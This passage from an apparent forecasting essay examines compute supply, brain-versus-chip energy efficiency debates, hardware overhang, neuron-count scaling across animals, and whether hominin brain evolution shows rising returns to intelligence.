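Companies also can't buy chips faster than suppliers can make the parts, however much they spend. An AI chip consists of a processor and stacks of high-bandwidth memory, joined on a shared base by a specialised packaging process. A shortage of memory or packaging capacity can therefore delay production even when there are plenty of processors.

Data centres also need electricity. OpenAI's data-centre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and the company forecasts more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. A gigawatt is enough for about a million American homes. Connecting a site to the grid can take longer than constructing the building. At Colossus 1, xAI brought in gas turbines because the local grid could not supply enough power in time. Companies can build more turbines, packaging lines and memory factories, but each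 takes months or years, so these constraints slow growth without limiting how far it can go.

### Energy per operation in brains and chips

Joseph Carlsmith's report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), uses several methods. One starts from the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. Each passes on an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at under 10 per cent.

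Dividing 20 watts by these figures gives the brain's energy per operation. Nvidia's B200 is a chip from the Blackwell generation, which now makes up most new spending. It can do about 4.5 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second and has a rated power of 1,000 watts. A data centre draws roughly twice its chips' rated power, so each operation uses about 4.4 × 10^−13 joules.

| Assumed computation of the brain (FLOP per second) | Brain's energy per operation (joules) | Chip's energy per operation, relative to the brain's |
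|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2 × 10^−12 | 0.2 times |
| 10^15 | 2 × 10^−14 | 22 times |
| 10^17 | 2 × 10^−16 | 2,200 times |
| 10^21 | 2 × 10^−20 | 22 million times |

Depending on the estimate, the chip is either several times more efficient than the brain or millions of times less. No direct count can settle which estimate is right, because the brain doesn't do floating-point arithmetic. Chips compare worse with the brain on memory than on arithmetic. Jacob Cannell, a graphics programmer who writes about neuroscience and AI, pointed out in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that a single graphics chip of 2021 had enough arithmetic for a brain-sized network but less than a thousandth of the memory. Holding the network would take about a thousand chips, which could then run a thousand copies of it at once.

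### The Landauer limit

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing information has a minimum cost. When a device resets a bit, two possible states become one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total number of possible states to fall, so the device must release heat into its surroundings. The least energy it can release per bit is

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, E is 2.97 × 10^−21 joules, or about 0.02 electronvolts (eV), the unit that physicists use for energies this small. On 20 watts, the brain could therefore erase at most 6.7 × 10^21 bits per second.

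Real devices are far from this limit. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, which DaemonicSigil (2023) posted on the forum LessWrong, puts the minimum energy for multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally at under 0.32 eV. The B200 uses about four million times as much per operation, even excluding the data centre's overheads. Some of the extra energy is needed for speed and reliability. By Cannell's figures, a bit held by an energy barrier of 0.02 eV flips almost half the time, and a barrier of 0.1 eV still leaves an error rate of 1 per cent. Charging and discharging wires uses more energy still.

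The Landauer limit also applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer, which never discards information, could in principle use less energy per operation than the limit, but nobody has built a practical one. So the limit rules out very little that an engineer might attempt, and a device can use far more energy than the limit with no obvious way to improve.

### Cannell against Yudkowsky

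Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature. A neuron has to pump thousands of ions back across its membrane before it can fire again. He took this as a sign of waste and argued that AI could be much more efficient than a brain. Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) called the estimate badly wrong.

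Cannell argued that a synapse needs many ions because it represents a number in analogue form, by how many ions cross the membrane, and each ion is unreliable at the brain's low voltage. By this estimate, a synapse needs about 100,000 ions to be as precise as an 8-bit number, which is close to the number that neuroscientists measure. This implies that an 8-bit multiplication takes at least about 6,000 eV, and that the whole brain's synapses need between 0.1 and 1 watt. The brain's wiring needs about as much again. Since the brain runs on 10 to 20 watts, Cannell concluded that it is within a factor of about ten of the limit for its size.

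Much of the disagreement is about which minimum energy to compare the brain with. At Carlsmith's 10^15 operations per second, the brain spends 2 × 10^−14 joules on each operation. That is about 20 times Cannell's analogue minimum and about 390,000 times DaemonicSigil's digital minimum. The second ratio is close to Yudkowsky's figure of half a million. Both ratios can be right because they use different minimums. Yudkowsky later asked Cannell why a computing device should need such redundancy at all. The match with measured ion counts shows that synapses are good analogue devices, but it doesn't answer his question, because a digital multiplier could do the same calculation without 100,000 ions.

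Cannell similarly argues that when energy is limited, a large, slow memory is more useful than a small, fast one. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, a million times slower than a chip's clock. A brain-like machine running at a chip's speed would use about 10 megawatts instead of 10 watts.

### The physics objections

Cannell estimated the minimum energy for wiring by dividing a wire into "tiles" about a nanometre long and assuming each tile uses the energy needed to copy a bit. This gives a minimum of 10 to 100 femtojoules (10^−15 joules) to send one bit one millimetre, about what real chips use. Cannell and two others put up prize money for new technical arguments about brain efficiency, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) presents the winners.

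Steven Byrnes rejected the tile model. A signal travels so fast that when the voltage at one end of a chip wire a tenth of a millimetre long rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, the whole wire rises with it. Neighbouring tiles never hold different bits, so no bits are copied or erased. Another winner, who posted as spxtr, worked out a counterexample from the data sheet of a coaxial cable. If 1 watt enters 100 metres of the cable, 0.906 watts turn into heat, and the signal that comes out can still carry 160 billion bits per second. The loss is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, more than 150 times below Cannell's lower figure. The cable is far too thick to go inside a chip, so it doesn't show how to wire a better processor. But it does show that the tile model isn't a law of physics, because a real cable loses less energy than the model says it must.

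Cannell pointed out that the model also predicts the capacitance of chip wires, and the match seemed too close to be a coincidence. It may explain why the figure fits existing chips, since they spend much of their energy charging wires, but it doesn't show that every wire has to work that way.

DaemonicSigil objected more generally that reliability doesn't require losing much energy. Storing a bit reliably takes a high energy barrier, but a device could recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Moving a bit doesn't require a minimum amount of energy either, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell replied that conventional chips do lose this energy, that almost nobody works on machines that would recover it, and that his claim had always been about conventional computers. He accepted that he should have said so every time.

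Commenters also questioned the argument about size. Cannell had calculated that a brain a tenth as wide would reach about 1,180 kelvin if it lost heat only by radiation. But a commenter on *Brain Efficiency* noted that pumped coolant can carry heat to a larger surface elsewhere, as in data centres. Cannell said that this part of the argument was not central.

The contest's organiser had given a talk on Cannell's ideas but later became much more sceptical of them. That scepticism seems right about the physics, where "near thermodynamic limits" was too strong. The engineering claim is harder to judge. Cannell estimated that the graphics chips of 2021 were only a factor of 10 to 100 from their practical limits, and no critic showed how to build a conventional chip that does much better.

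### If the brain is efficient

Cannell thinks the dispute matters because it affects how suddenly AI could improve. If brains are a million times less efficient than practical hardware could be, hardware could still improve a million-fold after the first AI matches a person. That might take two decades at the usual pace of chip progress, or much less if AI did the work. If brains are near the practical limit, AI will reach human level only after most of the possible hardware gains have been made, which makes a sudden takeoff less likely. Cannell also expects efficient AI hardware to resemble the brain, with memory and computation in the same place.

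Even then, an AI need not be limited to a brain's size or power supply. One critic answered that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. Another argued that birds fly further per calorie than aeroplanes, but aeroplanes are faster and carry passengers, and jet fuel is cheap. Commenters estimated that electricity for a human-level AI would cost about $2,000 a year even on inefficient chips, a small fraction of a salary. Cannell agreed that AI could still be useful if it used a hundred times the brain's energy, and he never claimed that AI could not surpass people.

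Increasing speed is more complicated. The 10 megawatts for a brain-like machine running at a chip's clock speed would be a hundredth of what a gigawatt data centre draws, but no such machine exists. Cannell argued that a brain-sized network on ordinary graphics chips spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. Adding chips therefore gives more copies at about human speed, not one mind thinking a thousand times faster. A million copies in parallel could still do a great deal of research.

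Cannell also answered that increasing production takes time. In 2023 Nvidia made fewer than a million high-end chips a year, and he thought that even a tenfold increase would be slow. The increase came within a few years. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips, equal to 2 million H100s. This was fast for an industry, but still much slower than the takeoff Cannell was arguing against, which would take days or hours. An AI that designed better chips would also have to wait for factories to make them. Software can be improved without waiting for factories, and Cannell admits that his case there is "softer and less quantitative".

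### The hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is computing power that already exists when somebody finds a much better algorithm. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg explored the idea in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010). If software is the last thing needed for human-level AI, hardware keeps getting cheaper while researchers work on the software, so a great many copies of the first program to match a person could run at once.

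Colossus 2 can perform about 3 × 10^21 operations per second at peak. That is enough for 3 million brains if each requires 10^15 FLOP per second, 30,000 at 10^17, or three at 10^21. Accounting for memory would lower all three counts.

There is little sign of a hardware overhang in the sense of idle chips. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that supply was tight and that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30 per cent that year. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, and by the third quarter it was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that agents will make the shortage worse.

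But a developer with a far more profitable algorithm could outbid other users for chips already in use. The five best-supplied AI developers had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Others used the rest for jobs such as choosing advertisements, generating images and running smaller companies' models. OpenAI had 10 to 15 per cent of the total, so even if it rented every working AI chip in the world, its compute would grow seven- to tenfold. At its recent rate of growth, that would take about a year and a half anyway.

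A better algorithm could also make each chip more useful, even when data centres are already full. Cannell estimated that a brain uses between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP in its first thirty years. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by outside estimates, and training compute has since grown about fivefold a year. If Cannell's range is right, the largest training runs now use far more computation than a brain does in those thirty years, and a method that learned as efficiently as a brain could produce a sudden jump on existing hardware. The comparison leaves out evolution, which gave the brain much of its structure before it learned anything. Developers who are short of chips also have a strong incentive to adopt each improvement as soon as they find it, which uses up the overhang gradually, so a large jump would require a single large discovery.

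## Is the human brain a scaled-up primate brain?

A human brain is about three times the size of a gorilla's, and people can do a great deal that gorillas can't. If the human brain is otherwise an ordinary primate brain, biology may have something like a scaling law, in which more of the same tissue gives much more intelligence. Neuron counts support the idea that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain, because it has roughly the number of neurons expected for a primate brain of its size. The link between neuron counts and intelligence is much weaker, and it doesn't provide a curve that could be used to forecast AI.

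### Counting neurons

Textbooks used to list 100 billion neurons in the human brain and ten times as many glial cells, which support the neurons. In 2007 the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and a colleague asked senior researchers where these numbers came from, and none could name a source. Neurons are hard to count because they are much denser in some parts of the brain than in others, so estimating the total from a few thin slices can give the wrong number.

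The method behind *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) gets rid of the unevenness by dissolving the tissue. Researchers cut the brain into blocks and grind each block in detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. Each cell has one nucleus, so the number of nuclei equals the number of cells. The researchers stain the DNA with a fluorescent dye, shake the liquid until the nuclei spread evenly, and count the nuclei in a few tiny samples under a microscope. A second stain sticks to a protein found in the nuclei of neurons and shows what share of the cells are neurons. Suppose 40 nanolitres of liquid hold 100 nuclei and the whole suspension fills 100 millilitres. The block then contained 250 million cells, and if 30 per cent of the nuclei carry the second stain, 75 million of them were neurons. Careful counts from brain slices have given similar results,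 though some types of neuron lack the protein.

### The rodent rule and the primate rule

The counts showed that brain mass (M) rises with the number of neurons (N) at a different rate in each group of mammals:

rodents: M ∝ N^1.55

primates: M ∝ N^1.056

A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is 35 times as heavy, but a primate brain with ten times as many is only 11 times as heavy. The average neuron, including its branches, gets bigger as neurons become more numerous in rodents, but stays about the same size in primates. A capybara, a large rodent, has a brain of about 75 grams, 150 times as heavy as a mouse's, but by the rodent rule it should have only about 25 times as many neurons. A capuchin monkey's brain weighs only 52 grams but has 3.7 billion neurons, compared with the capybara's 1.6 billion.

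Herculano-Houzel's group fitted the primate rule without using human data, so the human brain was an independent test of it. The table gives neuron counts for the whole brain and its two main parts, the cerebral cortex and the cerebellum. The cortex is the folded outer layer that handles much of perception and planning. The cerebellum, at the back, is best known for coordinating movement.

| | Rodent brain of 1.5 kg (predicted) | Primate brain of 1.5 kg (predicted) | Human brain (measured) |
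|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 12 billion | 93 billion | 86 billion |
| Cerebral cortex | 2 billion | 25 billion | 16 billion |
| Cerebellum | 10 billion | 61 to 70 billion | 69 billion |

A rodent brain as heavy as ours would thus have about a seventh of our neurons. By the same rule, a rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain of about 32 kilograms. Our 86 billion neurons are about 7.2 times that rodent's 12 billion, and 7.2 to the power 1.55 is about 21, so the brain would have to be about 21 times as heavy as ours. Herculano-Houzel calculates 35 kilograms. The heaviest known whale brains weigh about 9 kilograms.

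The primate scaling rule closely fits the human brain as a whole, but most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum. The human cortex has about a third fewer neurons than the rule predicts. This is evidence against the old belief that humans have an exceptionally enlarged cortex, but it also means that the cortex, the part most involved in thinking, is only roughly a scaled-up primate cortex.

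The older argument for human uniqueness compared brain size with body size. The encephalization quotient divides an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for its body size, and humans have the highest value of any mammal, about 7. But gorillas do better than capuchins on cognitive tests despite having lower quotients. Herculano-Houzel suspects that the great apes are the exception, because their bodies are too large for their brains.

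The figure of 86 billion neurons is also uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that it is the average of four men's brains, and its 95 per cent confidence interval is 73 to 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women by the same method averaged 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. For the cortex alone, *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. The brains in the study of women were lighter than the men's, averaging 1,291 grams. For a brain of that mass, the primate rule predicts about 81 billion neurons and the rodent rule about 11 billion, so even the count of 67 billion is far closer to the primate prediction.

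### From neurons to intelligence

The human brain is about three times the size of a gorilla's but follows the same scaling rule as other primate brains, so evolution apparently didn't need a new kind of tissue to build it. The argument for scale is that the extra neurons could therefore account for much of the extra intelligence, and an engineer who enlarges a working AI design might hope for a similar gain.

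Herculano-Houzel calls the link between neurons and cognition "tempting to infer" but adds a comparison that complicates it. By the primate rule, a gorilla has about three times as many neurons as a baboon, and a human has about three times as many as a gorilla. Yet the step in intelligence from baboon to gorilla seems smaller than the step from gorilla to human, although nobody has a scale on which to measure both. Herculano-Houzel suggests that because neurons work in combination, the benefit may grow exponentially with their number, perhaps with thresholds. This is a conjecture, and we would see the same pattern if something other than the number of neurons had changed in the human lineage.

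The evidence is better for the other primates, because researchers have given many species the same laboratory tasks. In reversal learning, an animal learns which of two objects hides food, and then the experimenter swaps them. In delayed response, it has to remember for a while where the food is. *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* reports that a combined score from such tasks is strongly related to absolute brain size, which among primates is a good stand-in for the number of neurons. Researchers have also counted published reports of behaviour in the wild, such as tool use and learning from others. These counts correlate at 0.7 with the laboratory scores, according to *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. Two such different measures would be unlikely to agree that well if both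 were mostly noise. But neither puts humans on the same scale as the other primates, so neither can show how much intelligence the last tripling added.

### Crows and parrots

Birds are a useful test because their line separated from ours over 300 million years ago and their brains have a different layout. Neurons in the pallium, the bird counterpart of the cortex, are grouped in clusters instead of the layers and columns of the mammalian cortex. A crow's brain weighs at most about 15 grams, yet crows and parrots solve problems that many larger-brained mammals can't. Their neurons are small and tightly packed. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016) found that parrots and songbirds, which include crows, have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass.

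Neuron numbers therefore explain some, but not all, of what brain size can't. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* found that ravens performed on a par with great apes in tests of these skills. Doubling the primate rule's figure for a 15-gram brain gives a raven about 2.4 billion neurons, less than half the number in a chimpanzee's cortex alone. Either a raven achieves more with each neuron, or the tests don't measure the differences between a raven's abilities and an ape's.

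Most comparisons among birds use a cruder measure, the number of published reports of a species finding food in a new way, many of them anecdotes from birdwatchers. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* says that these counts follow brain size relative to the body, not absolute brain size, because ostriches, emus and turkeys have large bodies and poor cognitive skills. This is a problem for a theory in which only absolute numbers matter. However, a more recent survey, described in *Recent developments in parrot cognition*, found that innovation was linked to both absolute brain size and the number of neurons in the pallium.

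AI Impacts tried to compare the intelligence of birds and primates directly. It chose two species with about 3 billion neurons, the squirrel monkey and the blue-and-yellow macaw, and two with about 1.5 billion, the owl monkey and the grey parrot. It gave 83 people descriptions of how each animal behaves in the wild, with clues to its identity removed where possible. The participants judged the two species with more neurons to be more intelligent overall, mainly because those animals use tools. They rated neither birds nor primates higher as a group.

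This result fits the idea that the number of neurons matters more than their layout, but four animals and one decisive behaviour are weak evidence. The matching was also imperfect. Parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for every neuron in the cerebellum, according to *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit*, while the usual figure in mammals is 0.26. A parrot with the same total number of neurons as a monkey will therefore usually have more in the pallium, which does most of the thinking. If those neurons matter most, the parrots should have done better than the monkeys.

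### Elephants and whales

The elephant is a counterexample to the simplest version of the theory, that the animal with the most neurons is the most intelligent. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) reported in *The elephant brain in numbers* that an African elephant's brain weighs 4.6 kilograms and has 257 billion neurons, three times the human total. But 97.5 per cent of them are in the cerebellum. The elephant's cortex has twice the mass of the human cortex but only 5.6 billion neurons.

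Herculano-Houzel and colleagues took this as support for a narrower theory, that the number of neurons in the cortex sets cognitive ability. They suggested that the elephant's cerebellum is so large because it controls the trunk. This is plausible, since a trunk has no bones or joints and can bend in any direction, but they offered the explanation after seeing the result. They had earlier proposed that intelligence follows the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum, which would have put elephants far ahead of people. The evidence on elephant intelligence is largely a few demonstrations in which elephants recognised themselves in a mirror or cooperated on a task. Great apes pass such tests too, and the elephant's cortical count is only a little below a chimpanzee's. The researchers estimated the elephant's count by doubling the number from half of one animal's brain.

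Whales could refute the narrower theory as well. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) examined ten long-finned pilot whales, which belong to the dolphin family. They counted neurons in small frames placed on slices of cortex, then multiplied the density by the cortex's volume. The whales averaged 37.2 billion cortical neurons, about twice as many as humans have by similar methods. In *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums*, Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues (2019) used densities from four areas of cortex and concluded that the killer whale has more cortical neurons than any other mammal.

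Herculano-Houzel's group then dissolved half the brain of a minke whale, a species for which an earlier count from brain slices had given 12.8 billion cortical neurons. In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) reported 3.2 billion. Whales descend from hoofed mammals, and this was close to the number the team expected for a hoofed mammal with a cortex that size. They attribute the earlier figure to sampling, because the previous team had used 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, although neuron density varies fourfold across the cortex.

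| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 0.45 kg | 6–7 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 3.2 billion; 12.8 billion from slices |
| Baboon | 0.15 kg | 2.9 billion |
| Giraffe | 0.7 kg | 1.7 billion |
| Rhesus monkey | 0.09 kg | 1.7 billion |
| Pilot whale | 3.6 kg | 37.2 billion from slices; about 3 billion predicted |

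The lower whale counts are more believable, because they fit the pattern in other mammals and dissolving the tissue leaves no region out. Small samples don't fully explain the higher counts, however. Random errors should go in both directions, but the estimates for all ten of Mortensen's whales, with about 200 neurons counted in each, fell between 29 and 46 billion. The lower figure for pilot whales is a prediction, and the minke count comes from a single animal.

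Mortensen and colleagues say that the pilot whale's cognitive abilities are unknown, so even an agreed neuron count would test the theory only weakly. Most evidence on dolphins comes from captive bottlenoses, which can learn symbols and recognise themselves in mirrors. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues also doubt that all neurons are equally capable. Minke whale neurons have fewer branches and fewer points of contact than giraffe neurons, and they may use some of their energy to keep the brain warm.

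### What else changed in humans

A brain can have the expected number of neurons and still be wired differently. Genes found only in humans affect both the number of neurons and their connections. In laboratory experiments, the NOTCH2NL genes increase the supply of cells that give rise to cortical neurons. When researchers add another of these genes, SRGAP2C, to mice, connections between neurons mature more slowly and become more numerous. Genetics therefore supports both explanations. Herculano-Houzel accepts that changes in the size of particular areas, or in the fibres connecting them, may matter as well as the total number of neurons.

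*Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (Mahon, 2024) gives some support to the argument for scale. The types of cortical neuron and their basic circuits are very similar across mammals. The human frontal lobe, long thought to be disproportionately large, is about the size expected for a great ape with a human-sized brain. But Mahon also describes *Homo floresiensis*, a small human species that lived on an Indonesian island until about 50,000 years ago. Its brain was about the size of a chimpanzee's, yet it made sophisticated tools. If size were the main difference between us and apes, this species should have behaved much more like an ape.

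Humans also spend longer growing up. By Mahon's figures, about 28 per cent of human brain growth happens before birth, compared with about 40 per cent in chimpanzees and 70 per cent in macaques. Most of a child's brain growth therefore happens while people are talking to the child and showing them things. In AI scaling terms, humans differ from apes in training data as well as brain size, and comparing adult brains can't separate the effects of the two.

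More neuron counts won't settle this question. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* already compiles counts for 251 species of reptiles, birds and mammals. Intelligence scores that can be compared across species exist for far fewer, and related species aren't independent evidence, since they inherited much of their brain structure and behaviour from the same ancestors. Only one living species has reached human ability, so the data include just one example of the step that matters most for the argument.

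A high neuron count also doesn't always indicate high intelligence. Herculano-Houzel argued in 2023 that *Tyrannosaurus rex* had primate-like cognition, based on neuron numbers estimated from its skull. In *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) reply that neuron numbers rise with body mass in birds and mammals, so a large animal can have many neurons without being unusually intelligent. They add that some small-brained fish have abilities comparable to those of primates.

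The relationship also doesn't seem to hold within a species. In early data from Herculano-Houzel's laboratory, rats with larger brains didn't have more neurons, and she warns against using the results to compare one person with another.

### Neuron counts and loss curves

The primate rule has a fitted exponent, as AI scaling laws do, but it relates the number of neurons to brain mass and does not include performance. Its exponent of 1.056 is therefore not comparable to the 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues found for model parameters.

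A neuron is also a poor equivalent of a parameter, because a brain stores what it learns largely in the connections between neurons, and a human neuron has thousands of these on average. A human has about three times as many neurons as a gorilla. If neurons were equivalent to parameters, that would be like tripling a model's parameters without adding data, which by Hoffmann's formula would lower Chinchilla's loss by only about 1.3 per cent. Perhaps a small fall in loss can bring a large gain in ability, or perhaps much of the human advantage came from something besides size, but we can't tell which from neuron counts.

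These findings weaken one objection to AI scaling, that human intelligence must depend on some special brain tissue that engineers would first have to discover. More primate neurons, some rewiring and a long childhood were apparently enough. Bird intelligence suggests that the layout of the mammalian cortex isn't essential, so an AI wouldn't need to copy it. This makes it somewhat more likely that enlarging a good design will keep making it more capable. The findings don't show how large an AI would have to be, or whether any present design is good enough.

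The difference between rodents and primates is a reason for caution about that last point, as was the difference between LSTMs and Transformers. A biologist who had measured only rodents would have concluded that a brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh 35 kilograms, but the human brain has that many and weighs 1.5 kilograms.

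## Did hominin evolution show rising returns to intelligence?

Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection should enlarge a brain only when the extra tissue improves survival and reproduction enough to outweigh the energy it uses. Hominins are the members of the human lineage since its split from the chimpanzee lineage, and their brains grew to about three times their original size. Yudkowsky argues that extra brain tissue must have become more valuable as this happened, and treats this as evidence for an intelligence explosion. The fossils fit that argument, but they would look the same if brains had become easier to supply with energy or if life had become harder. They are better evidence against sharply diminishing returns to intelligence than for rising returns.

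### From brain growth to rising returns

An adult human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Yudkowsky assumes that natural selection divides energy among organs so that an extra unit would help reproduction about equally in each. If an extra unit did more for reproduction in the immune system than in the brain, mutations that moved energy to the immune system would spread until the two returns were about equal.

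1. Selection enlarges the brain only while the benefit of extra tissue, measured in surviving offspring, exceeds the cost of feeding it.
2. Growth stops at the size where benefit and cost are equal.
3. Hominin brains kept growing for millions of years, so this stopping point kept moving up.
4. The benefit of extra tissue must therefore have risen, presumably because mutations had improved the brain's algorithms, its ways of processing information.

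Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. If more thinking would bring little benefit, the brain should shrink and the saved energy should go to other organs. Hominin brains grew instead. This resembles the Jevons paradox in economics, where more efficient lamps, for example, can raise total spending on lighting because they make light cheaper.

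In a summary posted with the paper, Yudkowsky warns against treating brain growth as a direct measure of how much intelligence a larger brain provides, since the brain's algorithms were changing too. But the step from *Australopithecus*, an early hominin with an ape-sized brain, to modern humans did not take a hundredfold increase in brain size. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence against models in which every equal gain in ability needs exponentially more hardware. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a tripling of brain size would count as one step on a logarithmic scale, and nobody knows how many equal steps in ability separate us from *Australopithecus*.

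### Cheaper brains and harder problems

"Rising returns" can mean that each addition to the brain is worth more than the last, or that an addition at a given brain size became worth more over time. On a graph with brain size along the bottom, the marginal benefit curve shows the value of the next 100 cubic centimetres (cm³) of brain. It slopes downwards if the most useful tissue comes first. The marginal cost curve shows the cost of feeding that tissue, and for simplicity it can be flat. The brain stops growing where the curves cross. Yudkowsky's argument requires the benefit curve to have moved up over time, but the curve could have sloped downwards throughout.

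The brain also grows if the cost curve moves down. Suppose the marginal benefit, in arbitrary units of fitness, is 20 minus the brain's size in hundreds of cm³, and the marginal cost is 15 at every size. The curves cross at 500 cm³. Raising the benefit curve by 9 moves the crossing to 1,400 cm³, and so does cutting the cost from 15 to 6.

| | Cost of an extra 100 cm³ | Its benefit to a 500 cm³ brain | Its benefit to a 1,400 cm³ brain | Size where growth stops |
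|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 15 | 15 | 6 | 500 cm³ |
| Better algorithms | 15 | 24 | 15 | 1,400 cm³ |
| Cheaper energy | 6 | 15 | 6 | 1,400 cm³ |

If energy is easier to get, the last piece of brain provides less than half the benefit it did in the ancestor. Returns diminish throughout, yet the skulls are identical to those in the row above.

A better-fed animal could give up less elsewhere in its body to support its brain, even if each gram of brain burned as many calories as before. Mahon describes two ways this might have happened. Meat, marrow and later cooked food may have let mothers pass more energy to their babies, or a smaller gut may have released energy for the brain. DeCasien, Barton and Higham write in *Understanding the human brain* that people who live by foraging or small-scale gardening also obtain more energy per hour than other great apes do.

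Easier access to energy is unlikely to fully explain the growth in brain size. An energy surplus should have enlarged the rest of the body as well, but the brain grew from about twice the size expected for a mammal of the same weight to more than five times. Hominins also needed some intelligence to hunt and to control fire, so part of the extra energy was itself a return on intelligence. That energy could then have supported larger brains without any improvement in the brain's algorithms.

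The benefit curve can also move up for other reasons. Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, agree with Yudkowsky that a fixed benefit and a cost that doesn't fall should stop growth. They infer that the problem hominins faced kept getting harder. They propose that hunters killed off the largest animals, leaving later generations with smaller prey that required better tools and more cooperation. Other researchers propose that social groups grew along with the brains needed to manage them. Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, simulated a similar loop between brains and learned traditions. In the table, any of these would look like better algorithms. An AI developer could not count on the same effect, because a harder problem makes intelligence more valuable without making it easier to produce.

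### The fossil record

The volume inside the skull, which is close to the size of the brain, rose from about 450 cm³ in *Australopithecus* to between 1,350 and 1,500 cm³ in modern humans and Neanderthals. *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* gives intermediate volumes of 500 to 750 cm³ for *Homo habilis* and similar early species, and 900 to 1,150 cm³ for most *Homo erectus*. It gives only 550 to 775 cm³ for the skulls from Dmanisi in Georgia, which may be early *H. erectus*.

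Hominin brain size grew unevenly. *Australopithecus* had a brain about the size expected for a primate of its weight, and *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* dates the upturn to the appearance of *Homo*, about 2.5 million years ago. In an analysis of 233 skulls that Ben‐Dor and Barkai reproduce, the first clear increase comes 2.0 million years ago, and periods of growth alternate with periods of little change. The long-term trend across those skulls is a doubling of brain size every 1.7 million years.

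Hominin brains could have grown within each species, or larger-brained species could have replaced smaller-brained ones. The marginal-returns argument fits the first pattern better, since it concerns selection among members of one population. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) tested for these patterns using 285 skulls. They repeated the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data and of the hominin family tree to allow for uncertain dates, body weights and species labels. They found that relative brain size rose within species, and faster in later species.

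Two species are exceptions. *Homo floresiensis*, a small toolmaker from Indonesia, had a brain of about 430 cm³. *Homo naledi*, found near Johannesburg, had a brain of 465 to 610 cm³ and lived at the same time as Neanderthals. Brains in our own species have also shrunk somewhat since the end of the last ice age. These cases would be surprising if better algorithms always made a bigger brain a net benefit. They suggest that the net benefit depended heavily on where and how a population lived.

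### Did later gains take longer?

Yudkowsky also argues that if each improvement in intelligence had been much harder than the last, later stages should have taken far longer. By the paper's dates, 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *H. erectus*, but only 1.8 million separate *H. erectus* from *H. sapiens*.

The comparison depends on which *H. erectus* skull we choose. If we use an early skull of 700 cm³ and a modern brain of 1,400 cm³, brain growth speeds up from 78 to 389 cm³ per million years. If we use a later skull of 1,000 cm³, growth speeds up only from 172 to 222 cm³ per million years, and in percentage terms it slows slightly, from 28 to 21 per cent per million years. Neither choice gives a slowdown close to tenfold. However, these figures measure brain volume, which is a proxy for the intelligence that the argument is about.

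Selection on brains may also have become stronger. As hominins did more with their brains, competition among them would have depended more on intelligence, so later gains may have taken less time even though they required more selection. Püschel and colleagues think the strength of selection differed between species and periods.

Yudkowsky replies with a result from population genetics. In a population of N, a new mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading to every member, which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and needs about 875 generations, or 20,000 years. With a hundredth of that advantage, the chance is 0.06 per cent and the time is about 2 million years. If the benefit of each mutation had fallen that far, the brain would hardly have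 evolved.

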